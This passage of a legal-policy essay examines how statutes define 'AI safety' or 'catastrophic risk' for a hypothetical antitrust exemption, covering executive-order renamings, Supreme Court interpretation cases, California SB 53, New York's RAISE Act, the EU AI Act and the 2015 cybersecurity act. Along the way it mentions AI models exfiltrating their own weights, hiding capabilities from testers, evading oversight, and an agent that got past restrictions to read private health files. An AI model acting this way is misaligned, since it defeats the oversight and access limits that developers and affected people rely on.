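Pistillo and colleagues then match behaviours seen in experiments to familiar insider offences. A model that secretly passes classified information to outsiders has leaked it, and one that copies its own weights to an outside system might have committed theft. They concede that behaviour in artificial tests doesn't prove that models will behave the same way in use, but they think it justifies precautions that agencies already know how to take, such as testing models before giving them access, monitoring them continuously and revoking their access when something looks wrong.

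This is convincing as advice to a security department, but much weaker as a way to interpret the word "security" in a statute. A guard can take away a clerk's pass without a theory of the clerk's motives, and the department can revoke an agent's password without a theory of the agent's.

Pistillo and colleagues identify the first problem themselves. Most existing insider-risk frameworks define an insider as "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover a model. The usual definition of an adversary has the same limitation. One entry on NIST's *adversary* page refers to a "person, group, organization, or government", but another refers to "an entity that is not authorized to access or modify information", which would fit the Medicare agent quite well. A court could adopt the second definition but would not have to.

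The insider comparison also fits some hard cases badly. OpenAI's agent was not an insider at the Australian portal, which had never given it access to the non-public files. It was closer to an insider at OpenAI, but it harmed someone else. The official definition that Pistillo and colleagues quote concerns harm to "the security of the United States", so a breach of an Australian health website would not obviously count.

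A model that conceals its abilities from testers fits the concept of insider risk even less well, because it may not have access to anything important before release. Pistillo and colleagues themselves say that lying and undermining oversight do not correspond directly to forms of insider risk, though they class both as behaviours that could make an insider more harmful.

The insider approach is also too broad if unwitting harm counts, because an office assistant program that emails the payroll to the wrong client would then be an insider threat to the business. An exemption for "AI security" might then protect rivals who agreed to delay almost any product that sometimes mishandles data, and a company whose own product was running late would benefit from such an agreement. A court could exclude these cases by requiring that the model intended the harm, but the parties would then have to argue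 about whether a machine can intend anything, which is the question the insider approach was supposed to avoid.

A legislature could deal with the first problem by stating in the act that an AI system can be an adversary whether or not a person directs it. The act would then cover the Medicare agent, and A and B's second agreement would be much safer to sign. But these effects would come from the added sentence, which would have the same effects in an act about "AI safety".

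## What a change of name can and cannot change in law

Adding a sentence to an act can have this effect because American courts follow the legislature's definitions, whatever names officials prefer. In autumn 2026, for example, President Trump changed the government's name for an entire technology but kept its legal definition.

### One technology, two names

Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 29 September, and it led to the US institute's third name. In it, he told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes a further instruction that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms wherever the order applies.

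Trump had tried out the name at the United Nations a week earlier. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

The order has much less legal effect than its tone suggests. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (Wiley Rein, 2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the new wording applies only to future non-statutory documents. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording until someone with the power to amend them does. A company that agreed in 2025 to supply an agency with "AI testing" still owes the same testing.

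Trump also had to define the new term, "Super Intelligence", and he gave it the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has under section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. Congress wrote that definition into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. As reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, it covers a "machine-based system" that can pursue objectives set by people and "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Such a system uses input from machines and people to perceive an environment, turns those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and uses the models to work out options for information or action.

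A spam filter would probably fit this definition, because someone gives it the objective of keeping junk out of an inbox, and it predicts which messages are junk and moves them. A federal press release now uses the term "super intelligence" for systems that fit the definition.

The definition is also broad enough to cover the most advanced systems. Congress wrote "can", so a system should qualify based on what it is able to do, even when it disobeys. For the same reason, an AI agent pursuing its own goal should qualify, though a lawyer might argue that it has no "human-defined objectives" and so falls outside the definition.

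Biden's 2023 order defined AI by citing a section of the US Code. Trump cited the same section in January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's order, though the two presidents agreed on little else in AI policy. The definition has stayed the same through the revocation and the renaming of the US institute, mainly because it was in an act of Congress and neither president needed to change it.

Trump may still want to replace the 2021 statutory definition of AI. He gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose legislation defining "Super Intelligence", including possible changes to the statutory definition of AI. No proposal seems to have been published by 6 December, when *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still gave the 2021 definition as the meaning of the new term. Kratsios only had to send his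 text to the president, so he may have met the deadline without publishing it.

A draft from Kratsios would have no legal force until Congress passed it. It could then have a wide effect, because other statutes rely on the 2021 definition. Wiley Rein expects any proposal to affect the CHIPS and Science Act and the laws authorising NIST's work on AI standards, among others.

### Who uses the new name

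Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed a contrary order on 30 September, under which state agencies will keep using the term "artificial intelligence" "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". Trump has called people who still use the old term "the enemy".

Members of Congress have shown little interest in following him. On 1 December Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, guaranteed that from 2027 Congress would not call AI "SI" unless it meant a frontier language model at or near the level of real superintelligence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three House members published a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act in the same week. The draft's title contains both words that the administration had been removing from official documents.

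Federal agencies have mostly complied, but Giella found both names in use. On its page about Pax Silica, a project to strengthen the AI supply chain, the State Department calls the project its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", and half of the 12 Office of Science projects it listed have "AI" in their names. NIST lists its AI Risk Management Framework under the heading "Super intelligence".

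Trump allowed some of this mixture. He set no deadline for agencies to switch and did not require them to retitle documents they had already issued, so they may leave "AI" on old pages.

The name change creates practical problems for people who have to use both vocabularies. Wiley Rein warns that federal terms may diverge from those in state laws, industry standards and companies' compliance programmes. A California company bidding for a federal contract might have to show that its "AI policy" satisfies a requirement for an "SI policy". This is a nuisance, but the company can deal with it by citing the definition, because both terms refer to the same systems.

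### The Department of Defense's second title

Trump had done something similar with the Department of Defense a year earlier. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War* (2025) describes "Department of War" as a "secondary title", which officials may use in correspondence, public communications, ceremonies and non-statutory documents. Military.com's *The Department of War?* (2025) compares this to a company that trades under a brand name while its contracts, debts and tax records stay under its registered name.

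The office of the department's inspector general, which investigates fraud and waste, has limited where its staff may use the new title. *Guidance for use of Department of War Secondary Titles* (Bern, 2026), a memo of 1 April 2026, tells staff to use it on letterhead, in reports and in email signatures. They must also use an official background image when they meet outsiders by video. But they may not use the title in subpoenas, court filings or agreements with organisations outside the department, and the office's criminal investigators may not use it at all. A standard footnote states that the new title does not affect the inspector general's statutory title or authorities.

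According to Defense One's *Pentagon investigators blocked from using 'War Department' in official documents* (2026), the main concern appeared to be that the unofficial name could undermine a criminal case. If investigators served a subpoena in the name of the Department of War, a contractor accused of fraud could question in court whether that department exists.

No court seems to have ruled on whether the secondary title has legal effect. Bern's memo is good evidence of the inspector general's office's view, since the office could have lost cases over it, but the memo lacks the authority of a court judgment. The Congressional Research Service also keeps "Department of Defense" as the main name and treats the other as secondary.

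Congress can change the department's legal name, which Trump could not do. A House committee voted in June 2026 to adopt "Department of War" by statute (Kime, 2026, *House panel votes to reinstate non-Confederate base names*). The full House passed its defense bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, and one section would make references to the old name in federal laws and records refer to the new one (EconoTimes, 2026, *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put 'Department of War' Name Into Law*). A Senate committee preferred to amend specified provisions of the US Code. In late October, Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, was still urging Congress to put the new name into law.

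The US AI institute, by contrast, has no statutory name to fall back on.

### How a judge would read the exemption

Suppose again that Congress had exempted AI safety agreements in late November 2023, and that customers sued A and B in 2027 over their delayed models. The judge would start by checking whether Congress had defined the act's terms.

When an act defines a term, that definition governs even if it differs from everyday usage. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), Paul Somers had reported suspected securities violations to his company's senior managers, and the company fired him. Most people would call him a whistleblower, but the Dodd-Frank Act defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Somers had not done. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the act's protection against retaliation did not cover him.

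The label still matters a little, because courts may consider its ordinary meaning when they interpret the definition. Carol Anne Bond spread irritant chemicals on a romantic rival's car, mailbox and doorknob, giving her a minor burn on the thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose definition of a chemical weapon, read literally, covered what she used. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that the act did not apply to her conduct. The Court reasoned that Congress would have said so clearly if it had wanted federal prosecutors to take over ordinary local assaults, and that nobody would normally call what she used a chemical weapon. A drafter should therefore choose a sensible label as well as a good definition. If Congress defined "AI safety" so loosely that it seemed to include fixing the price of chatbot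 subscriptions, a judge might well refuse to read it that way.

If Congress had left "AI safety" undefined, the judge would normally give the phrase its ordinary meaning at the time of enactment. The leading recent case is *New Prime v. Oliveira* (2019), in which a trucking company wanted to send a pay dispute with one of its drivers, Dominic Oliveira, to arbitration. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 does not apply to "contracts of employment" of certain transport workers, but the company argued that this exception did not cover Oliveira because he was an independent contractor. Today the phrase seems to exclude independent contractors. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the Supreme Court, ruled for Oliveira because dictionaries, court decisions and statutes from the early twentieth century showed that in 1925 the phrase covered agreements to perform work in general, including those of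 independent contractors.

A fixed meaning can still apply to things invented after the act passed. In *Wisconsin Central v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court explained that "money" in a 1937 tax act must always mean a medium of exchange, but that new kinds of money may qualify. Likewise, a 2023 exemption for AI agreements could cover kinds of models that didn't exist until 2027.

Until 2024 a new administration had another way to change what a statute did. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 decision, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if the agency had just changed it. In that case, the Environmental Protection Agency under President Reagan had decided that a "stationary source" of pollution could be a whole factory, not each piece of equipment inside it. The Supreme Court let the new reading stand although Congress had not changed the statute.

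The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges may no longer defer to an agency's reading merely because a statute is ambiguous. They may still find an agency's view persuasive, especially if the agency formed it when the statute was new and has kept to it since. Official views of "AI safety" have been inconsistent since 2023, which would make them less persuasive.

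A and B would also face the rule that courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly. In *Union Labor Life v. Pireno* (1982), an insurer asked a committee of chiropractors to advise whether other chiropractors' treatments and fees were reasonable. Alexander Pireno, whose bills the committee had examined, sued, alleging a conspiracy to fix prices. The insurer relied on a statutory exemption for the "business of insurance", a phrase Congress had not defined.

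The Supreme Court rejected this defence, although it looked strong because insurers decide which claims to pay every day. The committee's work did not spread policyholders' risk and was not integral to the relationship between the insurer and its customers, and the arrangement involved people from outside the insurance industry. If A and B hired an independent auditor, their opponents could make a similar point about an exemption that mentioned only developers.

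Even so, A and B would have a respectable case under the 2023 act. The British founding paper and Biden's order would support them, since both date from only a few weeks before the exemption. Anything Peter Kyle or Howard Lutnick did in 2025 came too late to affect the exemption's meaning.

Renaming an institute cannot by itself shrink an exemption that Congress has already enacted for "AI safety", because the phrase generally keeps the meaning it had on the day of enactment. But the choice of words could still matter if the phrase had more than one meaning then, or if Congress left its definition to somebody who could change it.

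### Four clauses that could still drift

If Congress passed a clause in 2027 saying that "the antitrust laws shall not apply to an agreement made to promote AI safety", a judge would look for the ordinary meaning of "AI safety" at that time, and the renamings of 2025 and 2026 would be part of the evidence. Customers challenging such an agreement could point out that Britain had moved weapons testing under the heading of "security", and that Trump's main AI orders had used "safety" in their own provisions only about children. The parties to the agreement could reply that many researchers, and the sponsors of bills in Congress, still used the word for catastrophic risks. Reasonable judges might disagree, and until the Supreme Court settled the matter, the same agreement could be lawful in one part of the country and unlawful in another.

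Fixing a term's meaning at enactment prevents later shifts in usage from changing it, but also preserves any existing confusion. A and B could rely on the same clause more easily if Congress had passed it in 2023.

"Super intelligence" would be an even worse choice. AI developers typically use the word for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, while Trump's order applies it to spam filters. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* uses a third meaning. It would ban "artificial superintelligence", defined as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. If Congress exempted agreements on "the safe development of super intelligence" without defining the term, the exemption would cover A and B's models under Trump's usage, but under the bill's usage it would cover them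 only if they were advanced or dangerous enough for the bill to ban.

A statute can refer to a document that an agency maintains. For example, it might say, "The antitrust laws shall not apply to an agreement to carry out the tests that the US AI institute recommends." These words could keep their meaning for decades, but the institute can quickly change its list of tests. Whether a court would use the list from the day of enactment or the current one depends on how Congress worded the reference.

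Agency documents can change quickly after an election. In January 2025, Trump gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda that set rules for how agencies use and buy AI, according to the text in Counsel Stack. If an exemption had defined a dual-use model by citing Biden's order, it would have relied on a document that was revoked on Trump's first day back in office. The definition in section 9401(3) did not change, because Trump could not revoke an act of Congress.

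A clause could leave the decision to an official: "The antitrust laws shall not apply to an agreement that the Secretary of Commerce certifies as promoting AI safety." A and B might like this clause best, because they would get a yes or no before signing anything. But the answer could depend on who was secretary. Gina Raimondo might have certified a joint filter against discriminatory answers that Howard Lutnick might have refused.

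*Loper Bright* would not help much here. Where Congress has clearly given discretion to an official, a judge mostly checks that the official stayed within the limits of the act and reasoned sensibly. A phrase as loose as "AI safety" sets few limits. If the certificates expired after a few years, A and B would run the same risk at every renewal.

A statute could say, "Only the Attorney General may bring an antitrust action over an agreement to promote AI safety." This clause would stop lawsuits like the one that four AI subscribers filed in September 2026, but it would make A and B's position depend on the Attorney General's enforcement priorities. An agreement signed in 2027 could still be in force when the next administration takes office in January 2029, and the new attorney general might see it as a cartel and sue, even if the previous one had considered the delay a sensible precaution.

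The Justice Department's priorities matter less under existing law, because customers and state governments can sue regardless of its position. This is bad for A and B in general, but it makes the law less dependent on who wins an election.

Congress would probably combine these clauses. For example, an exemption might cover agreements to promote "AI safety", as the institute's guidance describes it, once the secretary has certified them. Each added clause would give companies more detail about what is currently lawful, but also give officials another way to change it.

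### What a fixed meaning is worth to the companies

A plain clause, without certificates or agency lists, would certainly be safer than one that relies on them. The sceptic could still argue that it would be safe enough, but A and B need to know what the clause means when they sign, and a court might not tell them until years later.

To prove what "AI safety" ordinarily meant on a particular date, the companies' lawyers would collect dictionaries, speeches, research papers and perhaps search results from large text databases. The customers' lawyers would do the same and find different examples. If the judge could not resolve the question early, the companies would also have to pay for exchanging documents and questioning witnesses before trial.

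Even a small legal risk could be expensive. If A's lawyers estimated a 10% chance of having to pay $300 million for the six-month delay, the expected cost would be $30 million before legal fees, for an agreement that may earn A nothing. A company that cared about preventing an attack might accept that cost, but its lawyers could reasonably ask why Congress had not made its meaning explicit in the law.

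Renewal could reopen the question too. Congress often gives such protections an expiry date, as it did with the 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. When Congress re-enacts a phrase that courts have interpreted, judges usually presume that it accepted their interpretation, but no court has yet interpreted "AI safety" in an antitrust exemption. If Congress passed such an exemption in 2027 and renewed it in 2032 before any case had reached judgment, customers could argue that the phrase now carried its 2032 meaning. A and B could answer that argument much more easily if the act defined the phrase, because Congress would have renewed the definition too.

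## Naming the harms in the statute in place of the word "safety"

A harm-based definition replaces a general word such as "safety" with a list of the injuries legislators want to prevent, often with thresholds. Congress might exempt agreements "to reduce the risk that an AI model helps someone kill more than 50 people with a biological weapon". A judge applying that exemption would need evidence about the model and the weapon, but would not have to work out what "AI safety" meant to officials in a given year.

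California and New York have enacted definitions that name the harms, and the EU has a looser one. All three use their definitions to regulate AI developers, but a drafter could borrow the wording for an antitrust exemption.

### "Catastrophic risk" in California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws. The term means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will "materially contribute" to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

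- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user

A risk therefore has to involve both a large enough injury and a listed kind of conduct. A chatbot that encouraged hundreds of teenagers to harm themselves over several years would fall outside the definition, because the injuries would not come from one incident and encouraging self-harm is not on the list. A biased hiring tool and a model that repeats an unpopular opinion about vaccines are also outside it.

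The causal test is fairly loose. If a man uses a model's advice to make a nerve agent and injures 60 people, he is the main cause of their injuries, but the model's developer may still have contributed materially. If he injures only 40, the attack falls below the threshold, though the developer may have been running a foreseeable risk of a larger attack.

California excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not contribute materially. It doesn't count a fall in the value of a company's shares as property damage. It also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. If Congress copied this last exclusion into an antitrust exemption, customers suing developers A and B over their delayed models would probably rely on it. They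 could argue that every step the model explained was already in a textbook. A and B could reply that expert help consists of choosing the right steps and correcting the user's mistakes, which a textbook can't do. This is a good reply, but A and B might need several expert witnesses to prove it.

The definition also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The legislature acknowledged in the same act that smaller models might pose catastrophic risks in the future.

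The definition uses neither "safety" nor "security", and it applies whether the danger comes from a malicious user or from the model itself. A and B have a bioweapons test and a test for models that break out of their restrictions. The definition covers the subject of the first test, and it covers the subject of the second if an escape could do enough damage. The old argument about which test counts as safety and which as security would be irrelevant.

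New York's definition is almost word for word the same. The amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same thresholds, causal test, kinds of conduct and exclusions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A bill in the Illinois General Assembly uses nearly identical language, so a court interpreting the phrase in one state could learn from decisions in another.

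An earlier New York State Senate print of the bill defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a developer "caused or materially enabled". The definition covered harm from weapons and from models that acted with "limited human intervention" and did something that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it. When another person inflicted the harm, the developer's activities counted only if they made the harm substantially easier to inflict or more likely. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the RAISE bill at one stage required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which is harder to show than a material contribution.

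### "Systemic risk" in the EU

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines "systemic risk" much more broadly. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market, due either to the models' reach or to actual or reasonably foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on a model and the people who use it.

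The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk has no minimum number of deaths or minimum cost. The act's numerical threshold, in *Article 51*, applies to the model. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of California's figure. The definition of systemic risk has no list of exclusions like California's, although the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use only for research before marketing them.

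"Safety" appears again as one item in a list of protected interests, and the act doesn't define it. In 2026, EU legislators amended the definition of a related term, "safety component", to explain that a part has a safety function if its maker intends it to protect people's health and safety, or their property, from harm. They left "systemic risk" unchanged. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the act has made systemic risk a "flexible yet uncertain legal category".

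The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments that developers of general-purpose AI can sign, is more precise. It lists four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Under the code, loss of control means that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The code's definition of deception includes a model detecting a test and deliberately doing badly on it, which is how a model could cheat A and B's bioweapons test. The code also defines insider threats to include hostile operations by AI models as well as by people.

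But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signatories must also look beyond those four risks for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. The code's examples include discrimination, privacy and the welfare of animals and other non-humans. This breadth makes sense for a company deciding what to investigate, because looking into an extra danger does little harm. In an antitrust exemption, it would let A and B defend a joint filter on political claims as protection against harmful manipulation.

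### The federal bills of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, one difference from the state laws was that the deaths, injuries or damage did not have to come from a single incident. If AI agents acting alone stole $1,000 from each of two million people over a year, the total loss would be $2 billion, but under California's definition a court might treat the thefts as two million small incidents.

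The draft also defined a "critical safety incident", which developers would have to report, without requiring anyone to have been harmed. This would help officials learn about near misses. But the definition left out models that deceive their developers to get around controls, which California and New York both include in some circumstances.

Obernolte and Trahan developed part of this draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, including the two of them. According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, the July version would let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. A definition of danger would then determine which products a company could sell as well as what it had to publish.

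Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe two other federal proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. If it became law, A and B would have less need for an exemption, because they would already have to wait for approval. The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. As they describe it, the draft should cover the OpenAI agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal, even though the breach came nowhere near California's threshold of 50 deaths or injuries.

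### The harms that both sides list

The table compares dangers that governments of different parties have named in laws, orders or official plans since 2023.

| Harm | Republican or Conservative governments | Democratic or Labour governments |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | UK founding paper, 2023; Lutnick's statement, 2025 | Biden's order, 2023; UK renaming, 2025; California and New York |
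| Cyberattacks | UK founding paper; Lutnick's statement; Trump's order of June 2026 | Biden's order; UK renaming; California and New York, if no human meaningfully oversees the attack |
| Loss of control | UK founding paper; US incident guidance, October 2026 | Biden's order; UK research agenda, 2025; California and New York |
| Discrimination | UK founding paper | Biden's order; absent from the California and New York definitions |

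Weapons and cyberattacks appear throughout, whatever each government called them. Loss of control has nearly as much support, though Lutnick's statement omitted it. Discrimination is the least stable entry, and even two Democratic states left it out of their definitions of catastrophe. A drafter who wanted an exemption to survive several elections would start with the first three rows.

### An exemption that already works this way

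The antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers sharing information about cyber threats, or helping to counter them, only when this is done for a "cybersecurity purpose". The Act defines that purpose as protecting an information system, or the information in it, from a "cybersecurity threat" or a security vulnerability. A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to damage the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of the system or its information.

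A bank that discovers criminals sending its staff a malicious file can send the file's digital fingerprint to a rival and explain how to block it, and neither bank violates the antitrust laws. If they also discuss next month's interest rates, the exemption doesn't protect that part of the conversation. Congress stated that the act does not permit price fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, customer lists or plans for future competition. It also excluded from the definition of a threat any speech that the First Amendment protects and any action that merely breaks a consumer's terms of service.

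The act has no threshold of deaths or dollars, so a threat to a single laptop is enough. Congress could set the bar this low because the conduct it exempted, such as two banks comparing malicious files, rarely harms customers. A and B's customers, by contrast, would lose six months' use of a product, so Congress has good reason to require a more serious danger before exempting that kind of agreement.

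The 2015 act would not protect A and B's delay even if they were testing for hacking ability instead of bioweapons. A promise not to release a model isn't information about a threat or help in stopping one, and discussing release dates looks a lot like exchanging plans for future competition.

The definitions have lasted well. In 2018 Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to replace the part of the Department of Homeland Security that handled cybersecurity. The exemption still covered the same exchanges between companies because it did not depend on the old body's name or mission.

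The act's expiry date caused much more trouble. Congress had given the law about ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. A stopgap spending law revived it about six weeks later, in November, and Congress has since kept it going with short extensions. Companies lost their protection because Congress had not passed an extension in time, and none of this reflected a dispute about what "cybersecurity threat" meant.

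### A danger that became prominent in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with "unprecedented cyber capabilities", according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). Bullock says the policy debate then shifted remarkably, most noticeably among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks.

Suppose A and B each have a model that can find serious flaws in hospital software. They agree to hold both models back for 90 days so the software's makers can fix the flaws. They worry about a criminal gang that would choose a group of hospitals, direct a model to break in, approve each step and demand a ransom.

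An exemption that used California's or New York's definition might well not cover this agreement. Both laws count a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, and the gang is overseeing it closely. The model also hasn't evaded its user's control, since it is doing what the gang wants. A and B could reply that the same models might also attack hospitals on their own, but they would then have to prove a danger that was not their main reason for the delay. California's legislators listed "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers that worried them, but their definition leaves out attacks that human hackers closely oversee.

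New York's earlier print might have covered slightly more, because it required only "limited human intervention" and included aiding and abetting a crime. It could have covered a gang that chose a target and left the rest to the model, though probably not one that approved every step. The federal draft of June 2026 would have allowed losses from several hospitals to be added together. But the Future of Privacy Forum does not list human oversight among the draft's notable differences from the state laws, so the draft probably had the same gap.

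The EU's definition clearly covers the gang, because an attack on hospitals affects public health and public security. The code of practice also mentions automated discovery of vulnerabilities. The 2015 act's definition of a threat covers the gang too, since Congress defined a threat as an "action" without specifying who or what must take it. A and B could therefore lawfully tell each other about the flaws, but they would have no protection for the 90 days.

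The oldest American definition deals with the new danger better than the two state definitions from 2025 and 2026. It describes what an attack does to a computer system, which hardly changes as technology changes. California's definition also describes how much a human would be involved, and it ties the cyber risk to models acting alone. Lists of harms become outdated, but drafters can slow this by naming injuries without guessing how they will happen.

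### Thresholds, early precautions and politics

A harm-based definition protects A and B from changes in official vocabulary. However often Trump renamed the US institute, the meaning of "more than 50 people" would stay the same. Some of California's other terms are less exact. The act does not define "cyberattack" or "expert-level assistance", so lawyers could argue about both. But the argument would be about what a model did, which is easier to settle with evidence than what "safety" includes.

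The thresholds create a different problem. A and B run their bioweapons test because they don't know whether their models are dangerous. If both models pass, customers could argue that there was never a "foreseeable and material risk", so an exemption for agreements to reduce catastrophic risk never protected the companies. If the companies waited for clear evidence of a risk before signing an agreement, they might be too late to prevent an attack.

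A small change of wording would fix most of this. Elsewhere in SB 53, California requires large developers to describe how they assess whether a model has capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk, and how they deal with the potential for such risks. An exemption could also cover agreements to find out whether a model poses a listed risk and to delay its release until the results are known. The threshold would still describe the disaster A and B were trying to avoid, but they would not have to prove that the disaster had been likely.

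Even with that change, small incidents would remain a problem. When an agent gets around a restriction and reads private health files, its developer learns something important, even though nobody has died. If A and B agreed to delay their models after such an incident, they would have to explain how the same behaviour could kill 50 people or cost $1 billion. They might be able to do so for an agent with access to a power grid, but probably not for one that books restaurants.

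The choice of which harms to list is also political, whatever the drafters say about evidence. In New York, Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE bill unless its whole text was replaced with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Her compromise with the sponsor, Alex Bores, replaced much of the text but kept several important provisions. It lowered the number of victims required from at least 100 to more than 50, though no scientific finding during the negotiations had shown 50 to be the correct threshold. It also added evading control to the list of conduct and replaced the earlier print's broad category of crimes with a cyberattack and four named crimes.

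People who care about discrimination have reason to object to such lists, because an exemption based on one would protect a delay to prevent a massacre but not a delay to remove racial bias. Critics who fear censorship would probably approve of the same omission. Congress can't satisfy both groups, but if it names the harms, it has to choose openly, by voting on specific words. If it exempts "AI safety" instead, judges and lawyers will make the same choice later, after companies have signed agreements.

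### Keeping a list up to date

One way to keep the list from becoming outdated is to end it with a residual clause, a general category that follows the named items. After weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, Congress could add "or any other conduct by a frontier model that poses a comparable risk". Such a clause might have saved the hospital agreement, since an attack directed by a human could be as deadly as one a model carries out alone.

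Courts often read such clauses narrowly. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), John Yates, a fisherman, had undersized fish thrown overboard to hide them from inspectors. Prosecutors charged him under a law against destroying "any record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct an investigation. The Supreme Court ruled for Yates, even though a fish is a tangible object. Four justices reasoned that, next to "record" and "document", the phrase meant objects used to record or preserve information. If a judge read A and B's residual clause this narrowly, and took into account that California-style wording excludes attacks under human direction, the clause might not help them.

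The clause is safer if Congress keeps the threshold and makes only the list of conduct open-ended. It could cover any incident in which a frontier model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, "whether or not a person directs the model". A joint filter on political opinions would still be very hard to defend, but the clause would cover a new route to mass casualties without an amendment.

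Legislatures can also schedule reviews. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It does not have to review the definition of "catastrophic risk", so it could conclude that the computing threshold is out of date without considering the gap for human hackers. New York's review is wider, because the state office that must report annually from 2028 can recommend changes to any part of the RAISE Act.

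In both states these are only recommendations about the statute. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general issue regulations changing which developers the bill covered. Late amendments replaced this power with the annual advice, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Companies therefore know that the definition won't change until the legislature votes, but a wrong definition may also remain in place for years.

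Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports the FRONTIER Act, objects to rules of this sort. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he argued that "freezing them in place won't work" because AI moves faster than law. Congress's recent record supports him. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. A slow Congress frustrates anyone who wants to add a danger to the list, but it also makes the existing list dependable for A and B.

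An expiry date puts more pressure on Congress than a report does, because the law lapses if Congress does nothing. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A similar limit on an antitrust exemption would regularly give opponents a chance to show that companies had abused it, and supporters a chance to add new dangers to the statute's list.

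But after a lapse, the 2015 act protects only the actions that companies took beforehand. This works well for exchanges of information because each one is over quickly, whereas A and B's delay lasts for months. If they began waiting in March and the exemption expired on 1 July, their conduct through June would be protected, but from July each company would have to choose between releasing its model early and risking triple damages. Congress could avoid this by protecting any agreement signed before the expiry date until the agreement ends, with a maximum term so that nobody could sign a permanent one on the last day.

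## Leaving the meaning of "AI safety" to an agency

Congress could keep the list from going out of date by letting an agency update it. An office that tests AI models all year will probably notice a new danger before Congress does, and it can revise a document in months. A drafter can give an agency this job through a cross-reference, a power to certify agreements or a power to make rules.

### Three sample clauses

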